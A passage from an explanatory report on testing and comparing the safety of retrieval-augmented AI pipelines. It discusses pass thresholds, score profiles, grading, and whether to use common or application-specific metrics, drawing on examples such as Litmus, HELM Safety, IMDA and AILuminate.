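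Comparing a RAG system with its underlying model is a particularly good test because it shows whether adding documents made the system less safe. The comparison isn't enough on its own, however, because a system built on an unsafe model can pass it and still be unsafe.

Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, combines an overall score with a stricter rule for high-stakes failures. The default pass mark is 95 percent safe responses, so a system tested on all 1,600 prompts could give 80 unsafe responses and still meet it. But any failure in a high-stakes category, such as advice that could mislead citizens, requires investigation whatever the overall score.

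Thresholds are unreliable for pipelines whose true scores are close to the minimum. A pipeline with a true harmlessness of 0.95 would pass a minimum of 0.95 only about half the time, because its score on 346 questions would vary by about 2.3 percentage points in either direction. A tester can require the whole confidence interval to be above the minimum, or send borderline cases for human review, as the AGO gate does.

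Thresholds also don't rank the pipelines that pass, so a buyer with three acceptable products still has to choose among them, perhaps by price or by the property that matters most for the job.

### Separate profiles

The third option is to publish the scores side by side without combining them. Such a profile ranks two pipelines only if one is at least as good as the other on every property and better on at least one. A pipeline C with scores of 0.78, 0.94 and 0.80 would rank below B under any weights, so a buyer could rule it out. A and B would remain unranked, which accurately reflects the evidence.

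The more properties a profile has, the less often it produces a ranking. If the scores were unrelated, one of two pipelines would lead on every property 25 percent of the time with three properties, but only about 3 percent of the time with six. Real scores are related, sometimes in ways that make a clear winner even less likely. Stanford HAI cites recent studies in which training a model to improve on one aspect of responsible AI consistently made it worse on others.

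Many buyers can't interpret a profile of six scores with intervals. Mattson's argument for grades applies here. Buyers who get only a complicated profile from official sources may turn to a vendor's own average. A reasonable compromise is to grade each property, as AILuminate already does for each hazard, and to show the underlying rates next to the grades.

### A common core or metrics for each use?

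The strongest evidence for a common core of metrics is the lack of comparable results without one. HELM Safety found current results for only 17 of 120 combinations, and nobody can compare vendors on tests that most of them never ran. A common core also saves small companies the cost of designing tests and lets people track whether pipelines improve from year to year. IMDA recommends public benchmarks partly for these reasons, provided they fit the application.

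One argument for setting metrics separately for each use is that different applications fail in different ways. CREX, a startup in one of IMDA's case studies, produces reports on hotels' carbon emissions. Its main risk is a wrong emissions figure, but attackers might also try to make the system report zero emissions. When the testing firm Resaro evaluated a tool that summarizes suspected money laundering, it checked whether amounts, dates and names were right, and included cases with missing or inconsistent data. Either product could score well on a general factuality test that doesn't cover the errors that matter most.

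A fixed core of metrics can also distort what vendors work on. If buyers look only at faithfulness, vendors have a reason to improve it even if correctness or coverage gets worse. Private test questions, like those in AILuminate, reduce the risk that vendors train on the test, but they don't stop vendors from neglecting qualities the test doesn't measure.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they want to specify different parts of a metric. A bank and a hospital can measure the same property, count the same unit, and use the same judging rules and aggregation method, but the documents, questions and pass marks have to suit each use. A hospital could then get comparable results by requiring every bidder to run the same metrics on the hospital's documents and questions.

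This would not rank all pipelines. IMDA hopes standardization will eventually support leaderboards for applications, since most leaderboards today are for models. Application leaderboards would make sense for products that do the same work, such as customer service assistants for airlines. If a leaderboard compared one of these assistants with a medical search tool, their order would depend mostly on how its designer weighted the two different jobs.
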